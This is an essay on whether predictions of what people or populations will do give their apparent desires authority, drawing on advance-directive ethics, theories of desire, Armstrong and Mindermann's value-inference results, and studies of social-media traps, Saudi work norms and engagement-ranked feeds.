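Funer and Hempeler explain the difference using advance directives, documents in which people decide on their future treatment while they still can. They quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who signs one makes a decision, much as someone who says "I promise" makes a promise. If a patient accepted a ventilator in a directive last month and the software predicts that he would refuse it, his doctors can follow the directive without working out which source is more accurate. Funer and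 Hempeler therefore rank a patient's own earlier decisions above presumed wishes, which are all a predictor can help with, and presumed wishes above other people's judgement of the patient's interests.

One reply is that the objection counts equally against relatives. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (making one's own decisions) from autonomy as authenticity (receiving treatment that fits one's preferences). An incapacitated patient lacks sovereignty whether software or her daughter predicts her preferences. If authenticity is what matters, a more accurate prediction serves her better, whoever or whatever makes it.

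Earp and colleagues also defend predictors on practical grounds. Decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and one review found no evidence that planning ahead makes people more likely to receive care that fits their goals. Earp and colleagues like the idea of letting software draft a directive. The prediction would become a decision once the person, while still able to, had corrected and approved it.

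The software's proponents don't want it simply to predict what the patient would have said. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drug given by drip, they think doctors should follow her deeper values and give it to her. Doctors must accept such a refusal from a conscious patient, so the software's output doesn't have the authority of her own decision, even when the software works as intended.

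### Where the comparison with a population fails

A population, like an unconscious patient, can't say what it wants, and some decisions have to be made before it can. Officials may be no better at guessing what the public wants than relatives are at guessing what a patient wants, and a tested prediction can improve on their guesses.

But substituted judgement respects somebody who was once able to decide. A population has never had a shared way of deciding, so, like a young child, it has no earlier will for anyone to carry out. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that predictions of what children will later prefer can't support the kind of substituted judgement used for adults, though they can help adults judge what is best for the children.

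Hannah Jones, a British girl, refused a heart transplant but later changed her mind, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. If her doctors could have predicted this, they would have had some reason to resist her refusal, although some philosophers think that young people who understand a decision have a right to be wrong. Similarly, a prediction that residents will come to like the buses is a reason to build bus lanes, but it doesn't mean that the residents have agreed to the lanes.

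Members of a population can also contradict a prediction. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health patient, Diego, who says that involving his family would harm him, while his clinic's computer model of him predicts that it would not. The model could be right about the effect on his health, but whether to involve his family is still his decision.

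Funer and Hempeler worry that enthusiasm for predictors will distract from helping people write directives. A town could make the same mistake by spending money on forecasting software instead of ballots, especially if its officials prefer the forecast to the result a vote would produce.

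## Whether a tendency to pursue something is a reason to supply it

Anyone who treats ascribed desires or revealed choices as more than evidence must hold that a tendency to pursue something is in itself some reason to supply it. Even a slight reason would matter, because it would decide between two road plans that suit the residents equally well.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn doubted that a tendency gives even a single person a reason to act on it. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagines being in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The state consists only of this tendency, and he doesn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else.

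His behaviour depends on his beliefs, so it isn't a reflex either. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, assume that the man will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes somebody has wired them to explosives. An observer who takes the intentional stance and ascribes to him a desire for radios to be on will therefore predict his behaviour very well.

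Quinn concludes that the state gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, even when he would lose nothing by doing so. The state may explain why he does it, but "it does not make the act sensible". Quinn infers that an attitude whose main function is just to dispose someone to act cannot make an action rational. The person must also think that the action leads to something good or away from something bad.

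Quinn asked about the man's own reasons, whereas normative authority concerns other people's reasons. But suppose a hotel learns that the man is coming to stay. If he would be miserable without a radio to turn on, his misery gives the staff a reason to put one in his room. In Quinn's case he would feel nothing either way, and it is hard to see what the staff would be doing for him by supplying one.

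### Behavioural desire and genuine attraction

Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) gives an account of what the radio man lacks. In an example Heathwood borrows from Justin Gosling, a man longs to go for a walk after a morning's work but goes, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed friend. Since he went voluntarily, in one sense he most wanted to visit the friend, but in another he didn't want to go at all.

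Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "desire". A person has a behavioural desire for something if they are disposed to try to get it, and the strength of the desire depends on what they would choose over what. Genuine attraction is finding the thing appealing and looking forward to it with some enthusiasm or pleasure, and it is stronger the more the thing appeals. Heathwood argues that only the satisfaction of genuine attractions is good for a person, because this restriction solves four problems for the theory that people benefit from getting what they want.

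In the first case, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one says she is full so that the other can have it. She got the outcome she chose, so a theory that counts behavioural desires implies she did what was best for herself. But she made a sacrifice, and Heathwood can say so because only eating the slice appealed to her. Similarly, a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes gets what he chooses all day, but he has a miserable month because smoking is what appeals to him.

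Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes him wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which he can always satisfy. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. If satisfying any desire were a benefit, Parfit would have done him a favour. Heathwood denies that the man benefits if the drug doesn't appeal to him. If it did appeal to him and had no bad effects, Heathwood would accept that he benefits, as people do from a new hobby. A platform company could similarly train its users to check for notifications without enjoying them. If satisfying behavioural desires benefited people, the company would benefit its users each time it supplied what it had trained them to seek.

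The fourth case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is at a museum when she overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be for a dinosaur to eat them. She now wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she would pay more to avoid it than for almost anything else she wants that day. But she knows she is in no danger, and her day goes no better than if she had never thought about it. So the amount someone would pay to satisfy a desire can be a poor measure of how much good satisfying it does them.

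Heathwood thinks that a being that won a game of chess as joylessly as the chess computer Deep Blue, and wouldn't mind losing, would get nothing out of winning. Such a being might do well or badly in the sense in which plants and cars do, but he thinks that sense has no moral importance. He considers the objection that his view excludes too much, since a coolly rational being that tries to win and succeeds may seem better off. He suspects that people who think so are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. He also observes that economists like the behavioural sense partly because they can measure it through choices, but replies that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true.

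### What could appeal to a population

In Heathwood's terms, the town has at most a behavioural desire to drive. When a country celebrates winning a football tournament, millions of people are delighted, but each feeling belongs to an individual. A population's attraction to something could be the sum of such feelings. The town's commuters are attracted to getting to work sooner, and none of them is attracted to driving for its own sake, so a planner who added up their attractions would plan for buses.

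A record of behaviour may also not show whether someone is drawn to one outcome or dreads its opposite. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* distinguishes the two. Someone may hate the thought of ants crawling all over her without taking any delight in an ordinary ant-free day. Frustrating her desire to avoid them would make her much worse off, but satisfying it hardly makes her better off. Similarly, one commuter might drive because she loves her car and another because he dreads the bus stop after dark, yet their journey records could be identical. A wider road gives the first something she enjoys, but the second might be just as happy with better lighting at the stop.

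Smithies and Weiss hold that attraction gives people reasons because of how it feels. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts this and looks instead to the function of such experiences. If the function were enough, a population could perhaps have attractions of its own, even if it has no feelings. But the function would have to be more than producing behaviour, since the radio man's state does that too. It might include drawing attention to an option and marking it as worth having. Prices do something like this for a population. When umbrellas run short, the price rises and people start making more of them. Even so, it would be odd to say that umbrellas appeal to the public as well as to the people in it who want to stay dry.

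### Humean replies

A Humean theory of reasons bases all of a person's reasons on that person's desires. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* sets out the main arguments for such theories. According to two of them, a reason must be able to explain what someone does, or at least move them, so it must connect with something they want or would want after rational deliberation. The main objection, which led Parfit to conclude that theories of this kind are "built on sand", is that a chain of wants has to end in a desire that the person has no reason to have.

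In *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, Sobel (2019) defends the more modest claim that desires and preferences give people reasons in matters of taste. Someone who prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton ones has a reason to choose flannel, though neither fabric is better for everyone. We would want to know her preference before advising her, even if we weren't worried about interfering with her choice. An opponent can answer that the reason is the comfort she will enjoy. But on Heathwood's theory, to enjoy an experience is to want it while having it, so the reason still involves a desire. Heathwood nevertheless denies that her present desire is the source of the reason, because the desire involved in enjoyment lies in the future and is only part of what gives her the reason.

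Cases of taste don't show that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios. Sobel's examples are of loving, liking and being in the mood for things, and he sets aside Quinn's worry about bare dispositions, which Sobel and David Copp had begun to address in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*. Chang likewise argues in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action* that "feeling like it" can be a reason, but the radio man doesn't feel like turning on radios.

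A bolder Humean can say that the radio man does have a reason, though one too weak for anyone to notice. Mark Schroeder argues that philosophers shouldn't rely much on the intuition that somebody has no reason to do something. Smithies and Weiss likewise think that a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though his reason not to make himself ill is much stronger.

But they don't extend this to the radio man, and their argument for excluding him doesn't depend on intuition. They hold that a person has a reason, in the sense relevant to what it is rational for him to do, only if he could reasonably conclude on reflection that he has it. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing in favour of turning on radios. He has to watch himself to discover that he tends to do it, just as somebody has to count the cars to discover the town's tendency to drive.

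Even the bolder reply doesn't show that others have a reason to supply what a person tends to pursue, because Humean theories connect a person's desires to *that person's* reasons. The radio man's tendency could give him a reason without giving the hotel one. On a Humean view, the planner's reasons depend on what the planner wants, so if it doesn't care about satisfying the town's tendencies, they give it no reason to do anything. Adding a principle that people ought to help one another get what they want may not help, because that principle is plausible mainly when getting what they want pleases people or respects their choices, as it usually does, and supplying the radio man with radios doesn't please him.

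### The reply that the radio man has no desire

Smithies and Weiss also offer a way to keep the idea that desires give reasons, at least for basic desires, which don't depend on other reasons. They argue that, as we ordinarily understand basic desires, they give reasons as well as cause action. So the radio man, who has no reason to turn on radios, doesn't really want to. On their account, a basic desire is a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have such feelings. Unlike Quinn's view, theirs doesn't require any thought about what is good. They point out that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form such thoughts.

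Quinn wasn't sure whether the radio man's state was a desire. Either answer is a problem for someone who wants to derive reasons from the desires ascribed to a population. If being predictable in the right way is enough for having a desire, the radio man has one, and some desires give no reasons. If every basic desire gives a reason, being predictable in that way isn't enough, and they must also show that the town has whatever else a desire requires. They can avoid both problems only by insisting that the radio man does have a reason to turn on radios.

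### Two ascriptions that predict the same traffic

Even if tendencies do carry weight, a further difficulty is that an observer can describe the same behaviour as the pursuit of different things. For example, "the town wants to drive" predicts 1,000 cars, but so does "each resident wants a short journey", because driving is almost ten minutes quicker whatever the other commuters do.

The observed traffic has a probability of 1 under each ascription. By Bayes' theorem, observing it multiplies the odds between the ascriptions by 1/1, so the odds stay the same whether we observe for a morning or every morning for a year.

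Suppose the residents could choose between two traffic patterns for the whole town: one in which everybody drives, and a car-free scheme in which everybody takes the bus. If the town wants to drive, it will reject the scheme. If each resident wants a short journey, they will all accept it and save 15 minutes each. The daily record contains no such choice, because each commuter controls only one journey.

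Making the bus ten minutes faster would also separate these two ascriptions, but it would not rule out a slightly different rival, that the town wants whichever pattern leaves no commuter able to save time by switching alone. Like "each resident wants a short journey", this predicts cars today and buses if the bus becomes ten minutes faster. It is a strange thing to want, but no record of individual journeys counts against it. At today's speeds, though, a town that wanted this would still turn down the car-free scheme, because under the scheme any commuter could save time by going back to her car.

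A referendum would not settle the matter. If all 1,000 residents voted for the car-free scheme, the observer would have to either give up the strange ascription or say that the town had voted against what it wants. People often say such things about voters, and the behaviour itself does not rule it out.

### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how far such moves can go. They treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of a reward function *R*, which represents the person's values, and a planner *p*, which represents how the person turns values into actions, including any biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly and so can predict everything the person will do.

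Their first result is that every reward function fits every behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the values are. These four pairs all fit a commuter who drives every morning:

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses | Road plan that would serve the want |
|---|---|---|
| A short journey | Picks the better option | Buses |
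| A long journey | Always picks the worse option | Cars |
| To do exactly what she does | Picks the better option | Cars |
| Nothing | Drives regardless | Any |

In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*β* × E[*U*]). If we reverse the signs of both the reliability *β* and the utility *U*, their product and every predicted choice stay the same. Researchers who conclude that a traveller likes comfort have therefore assumed that *β* is positive.

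An AI system that is wrong about which values to serve can fall far short of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, there is a set of values it can't rule out under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't select the right pair. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour needs only a short addition to compute that behaviour by applying the planner to the values. Another short addition turns the behaviour into the pair in the third row by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third row is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, and roughly the same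 is true of the fourth. The second row takes very little more code than the first, because it only reverses both parts, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short to write. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but choosing a language for that purpose would assume the answer.

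Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex than the trivial ones. A description of a real person's values and biases would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and change their minds when the questions come in a different order. A judgement about someone's mistakes therefore adds information that their behaviour doesn't contain.

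Their results are about one person. With a population, the observer must also choose whose behaviour to explain. The observer could treat the town as a single agent that wants traffic and gets it, as one that wants short journeys and is very bad at arranging them, or as no agent at all.

### Choosing among ascriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour relies on "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They see this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Anyone using Dennett's method makes such an assumption openly, by first supposing that the thing being predicted is rational and has the desires it ought to have.

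One could fairly object that scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and that nobody needs ethics to dismiss the idea that commuters want long journeys but choose wrongly every morning. The assumptions that rule out the second row of the table are standards for reasoning well about minds and don't settle what anyone should do for the commuters. If the argument from rival ascriptions showed only that prediction must be supplemented by such standards, it would apply to physics as much as to road planning.

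But the argument still holds in a different form, because several ascriptions can be true at once. Each commuter prefers to drive as long as the others do, but would rather everybody took the bus. Both preferences are real and fit the traffic, so a planner who knows about them still has to decide which to act on. The second is the sensible choice, because the road plan determines how everybody travels and the commuters' time matters. This is a judgement about which preference is worth serving, and the planner can't infer it from traffic forecasts.

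This conclusion leaves open whether people's desires have authority. It implies only that if they do, that authority doesn't come from predicting behaviour. It also doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Observers agree less easily about what a population wants. For example, one sees a traffic jam as the town failing to get what it wants, while another sees it as a delay that residents accept so they can drive.

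### Wider data and richer theories of mind

Watching people in more situations doesn't determine their values if they may be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer could recover a perfectly rational agent's values, apart from differences of scale, by seeing it act in enough different environments. But for an agent that may be making mistakes, their proof already assumes the observer knows everything the agent would do, and its values still remain undetermined. They hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

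A planner can get better data by asking the residents. Formally, though, a survey answer is just more behaviour, and it supports "each resident wants a short journey" only if the residents understood the question and answered sincerely. The planner may reasonably assume both. But if some other account fits all the residents' behaviour equally well, and the planner still sides with what they say about their aims, then the planner gives their testimony a standing that it doesn't give to the best prediction.

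A richer theory of mind could instead explain which mistakes people are likely to make. On one such theory, many apparent biases are good uses of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult to infer values this way, and object that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Evidence about what happens in the brain might be more useful. If brain evidence showed that commuters compare journey times and pick the shorter, it would rule out the idea that they want long journeys and always choose wrongly.

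Anyone who relies on such evidence accepts that an ascription is right because of what goes on inside people, not just because it predicts what they do. This counts against the claim that "the town wants to drive", because an investigator would find 1,000 commuters in the town but no separate mind belonging to the town.

The investigator might also find that the commuters hate sitting in traffic and would love another fifteen minutes at home. This would be excellent evidence for a planner who thinks, as Heathwood does, that what appeals to people matters. But a model that left those feelings out could predict tomorrow's traffic just as well.

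## How far what populations do departs from what their members affirm

If asked, all 1,000 commuters in the invented town would say they would rather not live in a town full of cars. Real populations may seldom be like this. If people usually did what they approve of, a planner who served the values that predict their conduct would rarely go wrong, whether or not prediction gave those values any authority. In a few settings, economists and computer scientists have measured how far people's conduct departs from what they affirm, meaning the position they take when asked. An affirmation is evidence of what a person endorses, though she may answer hastily or to please the interviewer.

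What people do can differ from what they affirm because they are in a trap like the commuters', where each person's best choice adds to a result that many of them reject. They may also follow a practice because they wrongly believe that their neighbours support it. Habit or weak self-control can lead someone to do what she would rather not do, even when nobody else is involved.

### Platforms that users would pay to close

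Many students open TikTok or Instagram every day, and an observer who says that they want these platforms will predict their behaviour well. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether the users among more than 1,000 American college students also wanted the platforms to exist. Each user went through three valuations:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
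2. How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate, in exchange for money?
3. Would you rather that all participating students deactivated, including you, or that nobody did, and how much is that worth to you?

In the first valuation, a computer would draw an offer for one randomly chosen student at each university. If she had said she would deactivate for that amount or less, she would receive the amount drawn. Asking for more than she needed couldn't raise her payment and might make her miss an offer she wanted.

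In the third, students first chose between a campus-wide shutdown and no shutdown, with no money for themselves either way. Those who picked the shutdown then chose between it and a payment. A student who turned down $40 to have everyone off TikTok evidently valued the shutdown at $40 or more. The researchers told students that the other students would receive just enough to compensate them.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
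|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit if others had been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would give up for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to quit alone, so the first valuation supports the observer's ascription. The third valuation contradicts it for most of the TikTok users. For Instagram, the average user would have paid for a shutdown, but the median user would have needed about $10 to accept one, because those who disliked the platform tended to dislike it strongly. A planner would therefore close Instagram on campus for a month if they added up the dollar valuations, but not if they followed the majority.

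Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. A campus where nobody uses the platform has value 0. When a share *X* of other students use it, *u*(1, *X*) is the value to a student of using it too, and *u*(0, *X*) is the value of staying off it. The first valuation measures *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), and the third measures *u*(1, *X*) alone. A student is in a trap when the first valuation is positive and the third is negative.

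For the average TikTok user, *u*(1, *X*) is −$24 and the difference is $55, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. She is worse off than she would be without TikTok, but she would be even worse off if she alone left. Students who were not on TikTok would have paid a similar amount, $65 on average, for the others to quit. The commuting town has the same structure, with minutes in place of dollars.

The model also explains how a company could increase use of its product without improving it, by making life less pleasant for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which display messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so make it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. If more people then bought iPhones, an observer would ascribe to the public a growing desire for them.

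The second valuation suggests that a promise among students to quit together would be hard to keep. Even after the researchers had asked everyone else to leave, the average user wanted almost $40 to leave too. Some students may enjoy being among the few who still have access.

To check whether students just dislike technology companies, or other people staring at their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, which shouldn't make non-users feel left out. The average user valued both access to these apps and their existence. The value fell between the first valuation and the third, so dislike of technology may explain part of the drop, but the fall was significantly larger for Instagram.

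Students' explanations support the model better for Instagram than for TikTok. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out as a reason for staying. But when the researchers asked such users how they would feel if they alone deactivated, about a third on each platform said they wouldn't much mind.

The sample is the main weakness. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who love a platform are probably less willing to consider leaving it. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. If these shares held for every Instagram user who began the survey, the overall figure would be about 47%, lower but still large.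 Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues expect the effects to differ in size among older users and children (*Product market traps in social media*, policy brief, 2026).

The campus-wide shutdown also never happened. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the study. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment thought a shutdown had about a 45% chance of going ahead, so they had some reason to answer carefully. Those who thought it more likely were no fonder of the platform. But the study can't show whether students would approve of closing a platform for good, or whether they would have stayed off it for the four weeks.

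### Parents and AI for homework

Parents seem to face a similar trap with AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 2,000 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month, $60 subscription to a leading AI model for their child. Parents named a price for each of several possible shares of local teenagers using AI, and the researchers acted on the price given for the share closest to the real one. The average price was more than 60% higher at a share of 80% than at 20%. In follow-up experiments, hearing about other teenagers' use had little effect on how good parents thought AI was, which suggests that they were responding to pressure rather than taking popularity as a sign of quality.

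Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, and 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use it, compared with 44% of the other parents. Yet they offered to pay about as much as the other parents, so sales data would not have shown that their views had changed.

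Parents may still buy for reasons that have little to do with pressure. According to Chicago Booth, more than 70% of parents said AI would help their children in the short run. Of those who supported a ban but let their own children use AI, only 20% mentioned fearing that their children would fall behind. Parents also risked nothing by saying they would prefer a world without AI in schools.

### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

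The commuters are stuck even though they know what their neighbours want, but in other populations people would act differently if they knew. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) report in *Misperceived Social Norms* that 82% of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35, surveyed in 2018, agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Only 4% had a wife who did. Because husbands commonly had the final say on the matter, an observer who saw only their behaviour might conclude that young Saudi husbands want women to stay at home. When the researchers asked the men to guess how many others had agreed, 92% guessed too low.

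Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it. It can last because people who expect disapproval keep quiet, and their silence leads others to expect disapproval too. Saudi men who often discussed women working with friends and relatives misjudged others' views on it only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them by a lot. A study of white Americans in 1968 found that most greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. An AI system that learned a population's standards from what people say in public could misjudge their private views in the same way.

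An experiment in Riyadh tested whether the misperception affects what men do. The researchers brought together 500 married men in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, so the average participant knew half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and about three-quarters underestimated the number in their group who agreed. The researchers showed half the men the true figure, and then every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

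Among men who hadn't seen the figure, 23% chose the job service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among men who had seen it, and the increase came from those who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the men who had seen the figure were also more likely to report that their wives had applied for work outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%) or interviewed for it (6%, compared with 1%). The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

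Women responded to the information too. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The share choosing the malls rose from 18% to 33% when the company told women beforehand that 82% of young married men supported women's working outside the home. A planner who saw only the company's usual hiring records would have concluded that fewer than one woman in five wanted the better-paid job.

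Peter Andre and co-authors reported a related pattern in 2024 from climate surveys in 125 countries. People tended to underestimate how many of their compatriots would give up some income to fight global warming. Respondents were answering a hypothetical question, whereas the men in Riyadh had to give up a gift card.

Even in Riyadh, the stakes were low and most men took the gift card, including most of those who knew what their neighbours thought. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to look for a job, and she may not want one. We also can't tell from his answer how he thinks a family should live.

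In *A Family of Norms*, Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023) asked 477 students at a university in Riyadh whether they agreed with several related statements. Like the married men, the students overwhelmingly agreed that women should be allowed to work and underestimated one another's support. But 86% of the male students and 77% of the female students also agreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and they did not overestimate how many others agreed. Women's low employment may therefore reflect a view that many people hold as well as a mistake about what others think. Telling students about the support for women's work did not soften their views on related questions, and hardened one of them.

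The Riyadh experiment also asked husbands about a decision that mainly concerns their wives. *Information and Social Norms* describes a survey of female students at a large public university in Saudi Arabia. The students had high expectations of working and underestimated their classmates' expectations. If only endorsed values have authority, what these women approve of for their own lives should count for more than what men would permit.

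### Attention and habit

Companies that rank social media posts by predicted engagement treat each reply, repost or pause as a sign of what a user wants to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

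Twitter's own tests found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their tweets. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. An observer judging by engagement might conclude that Twitter users want to be angry with their opponents.

Across all topics, users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users said they wanted from Twitter as a whole, but a worse guide for politics.

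Milli and colleagues regard this as evidence that the algorithm exploits automatic reactions that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. The audit fits that explanation but doesn't show that weak self-control is the cause. Someone may reply to an insulting tweet because she thinks lies deserve an answer, and still wish Twitter showed her fewer such tweets. The TikTok study has more direct evidence of a loss of control. Of the users who would have preferred a world without TikTok, 33% mentioned addiction when explaining why they still used it, compared with 11% of the corresponding Instagram users.

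The audit users' answers didn't change what Twitter showed them, so they had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet on the list, whereas people normally scroll past many tweets. The audit measured reactions at one moment, so it can't show whether users would be happier after months with a different feed. In a later experiment that came closer to testing this, researchers followed users for two months, with weekly surveys, and compared an engagement-based feed with one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters (Northwestern University, 2026). The second feed exposed people to less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

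Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to the user's answer and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. People may sincerely want to hear less from those who disagree with them, and a designer who serves that wish is following what they affirm.

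Users could give only three answers, so many tweets had the same score, and the researchers first broke these ties at random. When they instead favoured less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users saw no extra content from their own side. Users' answers were compatible with either feed, so the researchers had to choose between them on other grounds.

### Whether affirmations are any more reliable

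Someone who infers a population's values from its conduct can object that all these studies compare behaviour with talk, and that people like to appear better than they are. More people tell pollsters that they voted than voted. If respondents exaggerate their virtues, a gap between what they say and what they do may show only that what they say is false.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this objection by giving some of the men in their national survey a list of opinions and asking only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same list with the statement about women's work added. No individual's answer revealed his view on that statement, but the researchers could estimate how many men supported it from the difference between the average counts. The average was 0.8 higher for the longer list, which means 80% of the men agreed with the statement. That is almost the same as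 the 82% who agreed when asked directly, so the men don't seem to have exaggerated their support.

The TikTok study counts against the objection in another way. If students condemned the platform only to look good, they should have condemned it most when their answer had no consequences. But 60% of TikTok users chose a campus-wide shutdown that they thought might happen, while only 33% said, in a hypothetical question, that they would prefer a world without TikTok. Instagram users showed the opposite pattern, with 46% choosing the shutdown and 57% preferring a world without Instagram.

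Another problem with these figures is that what people affirm depends heavily on the question. A student could sensibly favour a month without TikTok on one campus and oppose a world without it. Other shifts are harder to explain. When navigation-app users ranked three possible outcomes, 25% put everybody giving up the apps first, but only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools by 3 to 1*, found that 75% of parents favoured a pause, well above either figure in the study of AI subscriptions. Someone who wants to serve what parents endorse has to decide whether that is a pause, a ban or a world in which the question never arose.

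Real stakes would help, but researchers have mostly attached them to one side of the comparison.

| What researchers measured | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|
| Price of quitting TikTok or Instagram alone | An offer of money to one student per university |
| Wish for everyone on campus to quit | A four-week shutdown that never took place |
| Preference for a world without the platform | Nothing |
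| Saudi men's support for women's work | Nothing |
| Willingness to sign a wife up for the job service | A $5 gift card |
| Parents' demand for an AI subscription | The subscription or a cash bonus |
| Parents' preference for no student use of AI | Nothing |
| Twitter users' wish to see a tweet | Nothing |

Researchers can give one parent a subscription, but they can't create a world in which no student uses AI. So most of the evidence from choices with real consequences is about what people choose for themselves, while most of the evidence about what they want for everybody comes only from what they say. The study of a campus-wide shutdown is the main exception. It matters so much, despite its sample, because the researchers asked students to choose for a group and told them that the choice might count.

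### When conduct is a good guide

Conduct is a better guide when a person's choice settles the outcome she cares about. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and the researchers put some of the choices into effect. Participants showed no demand for a more flattering chatbot, although Kazeev and Phan report that users tend to reward flattery when they rate replies. Participants chose GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points, and rated it more useful and more enjoyable. No participant's choice depended on what the others were using, and participants' choices agreed with their judgements.

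Even when a person chooses alone, an observer can misread the choice if the options don't include what the person wants. People who accept personalised AI services despite the risk of a data leak seem to care little about privacy. But in an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), such people bid more than economic theory predicted for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. They apparently wanted both the service and the security, which their earlier choice hadn't offered together. Few real labels can guarantee this, so ordinary purchases might never have revealed that preference.

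Before relying on conduct, a planner can therefore test whether people would act differently in other conditions. The planner can let them choose on behalf of the whole group, to see what they would do if others acted differently; publish the results of an anonymous poll, to see what they would do if they knew what others thought; or ask them later whether they are glad of what they did, to see whether more time would have changed their decision. If their behaviour or judgement changes, the original record was a poor guide to what they affirm, even if it accurately predicted what they would do next.

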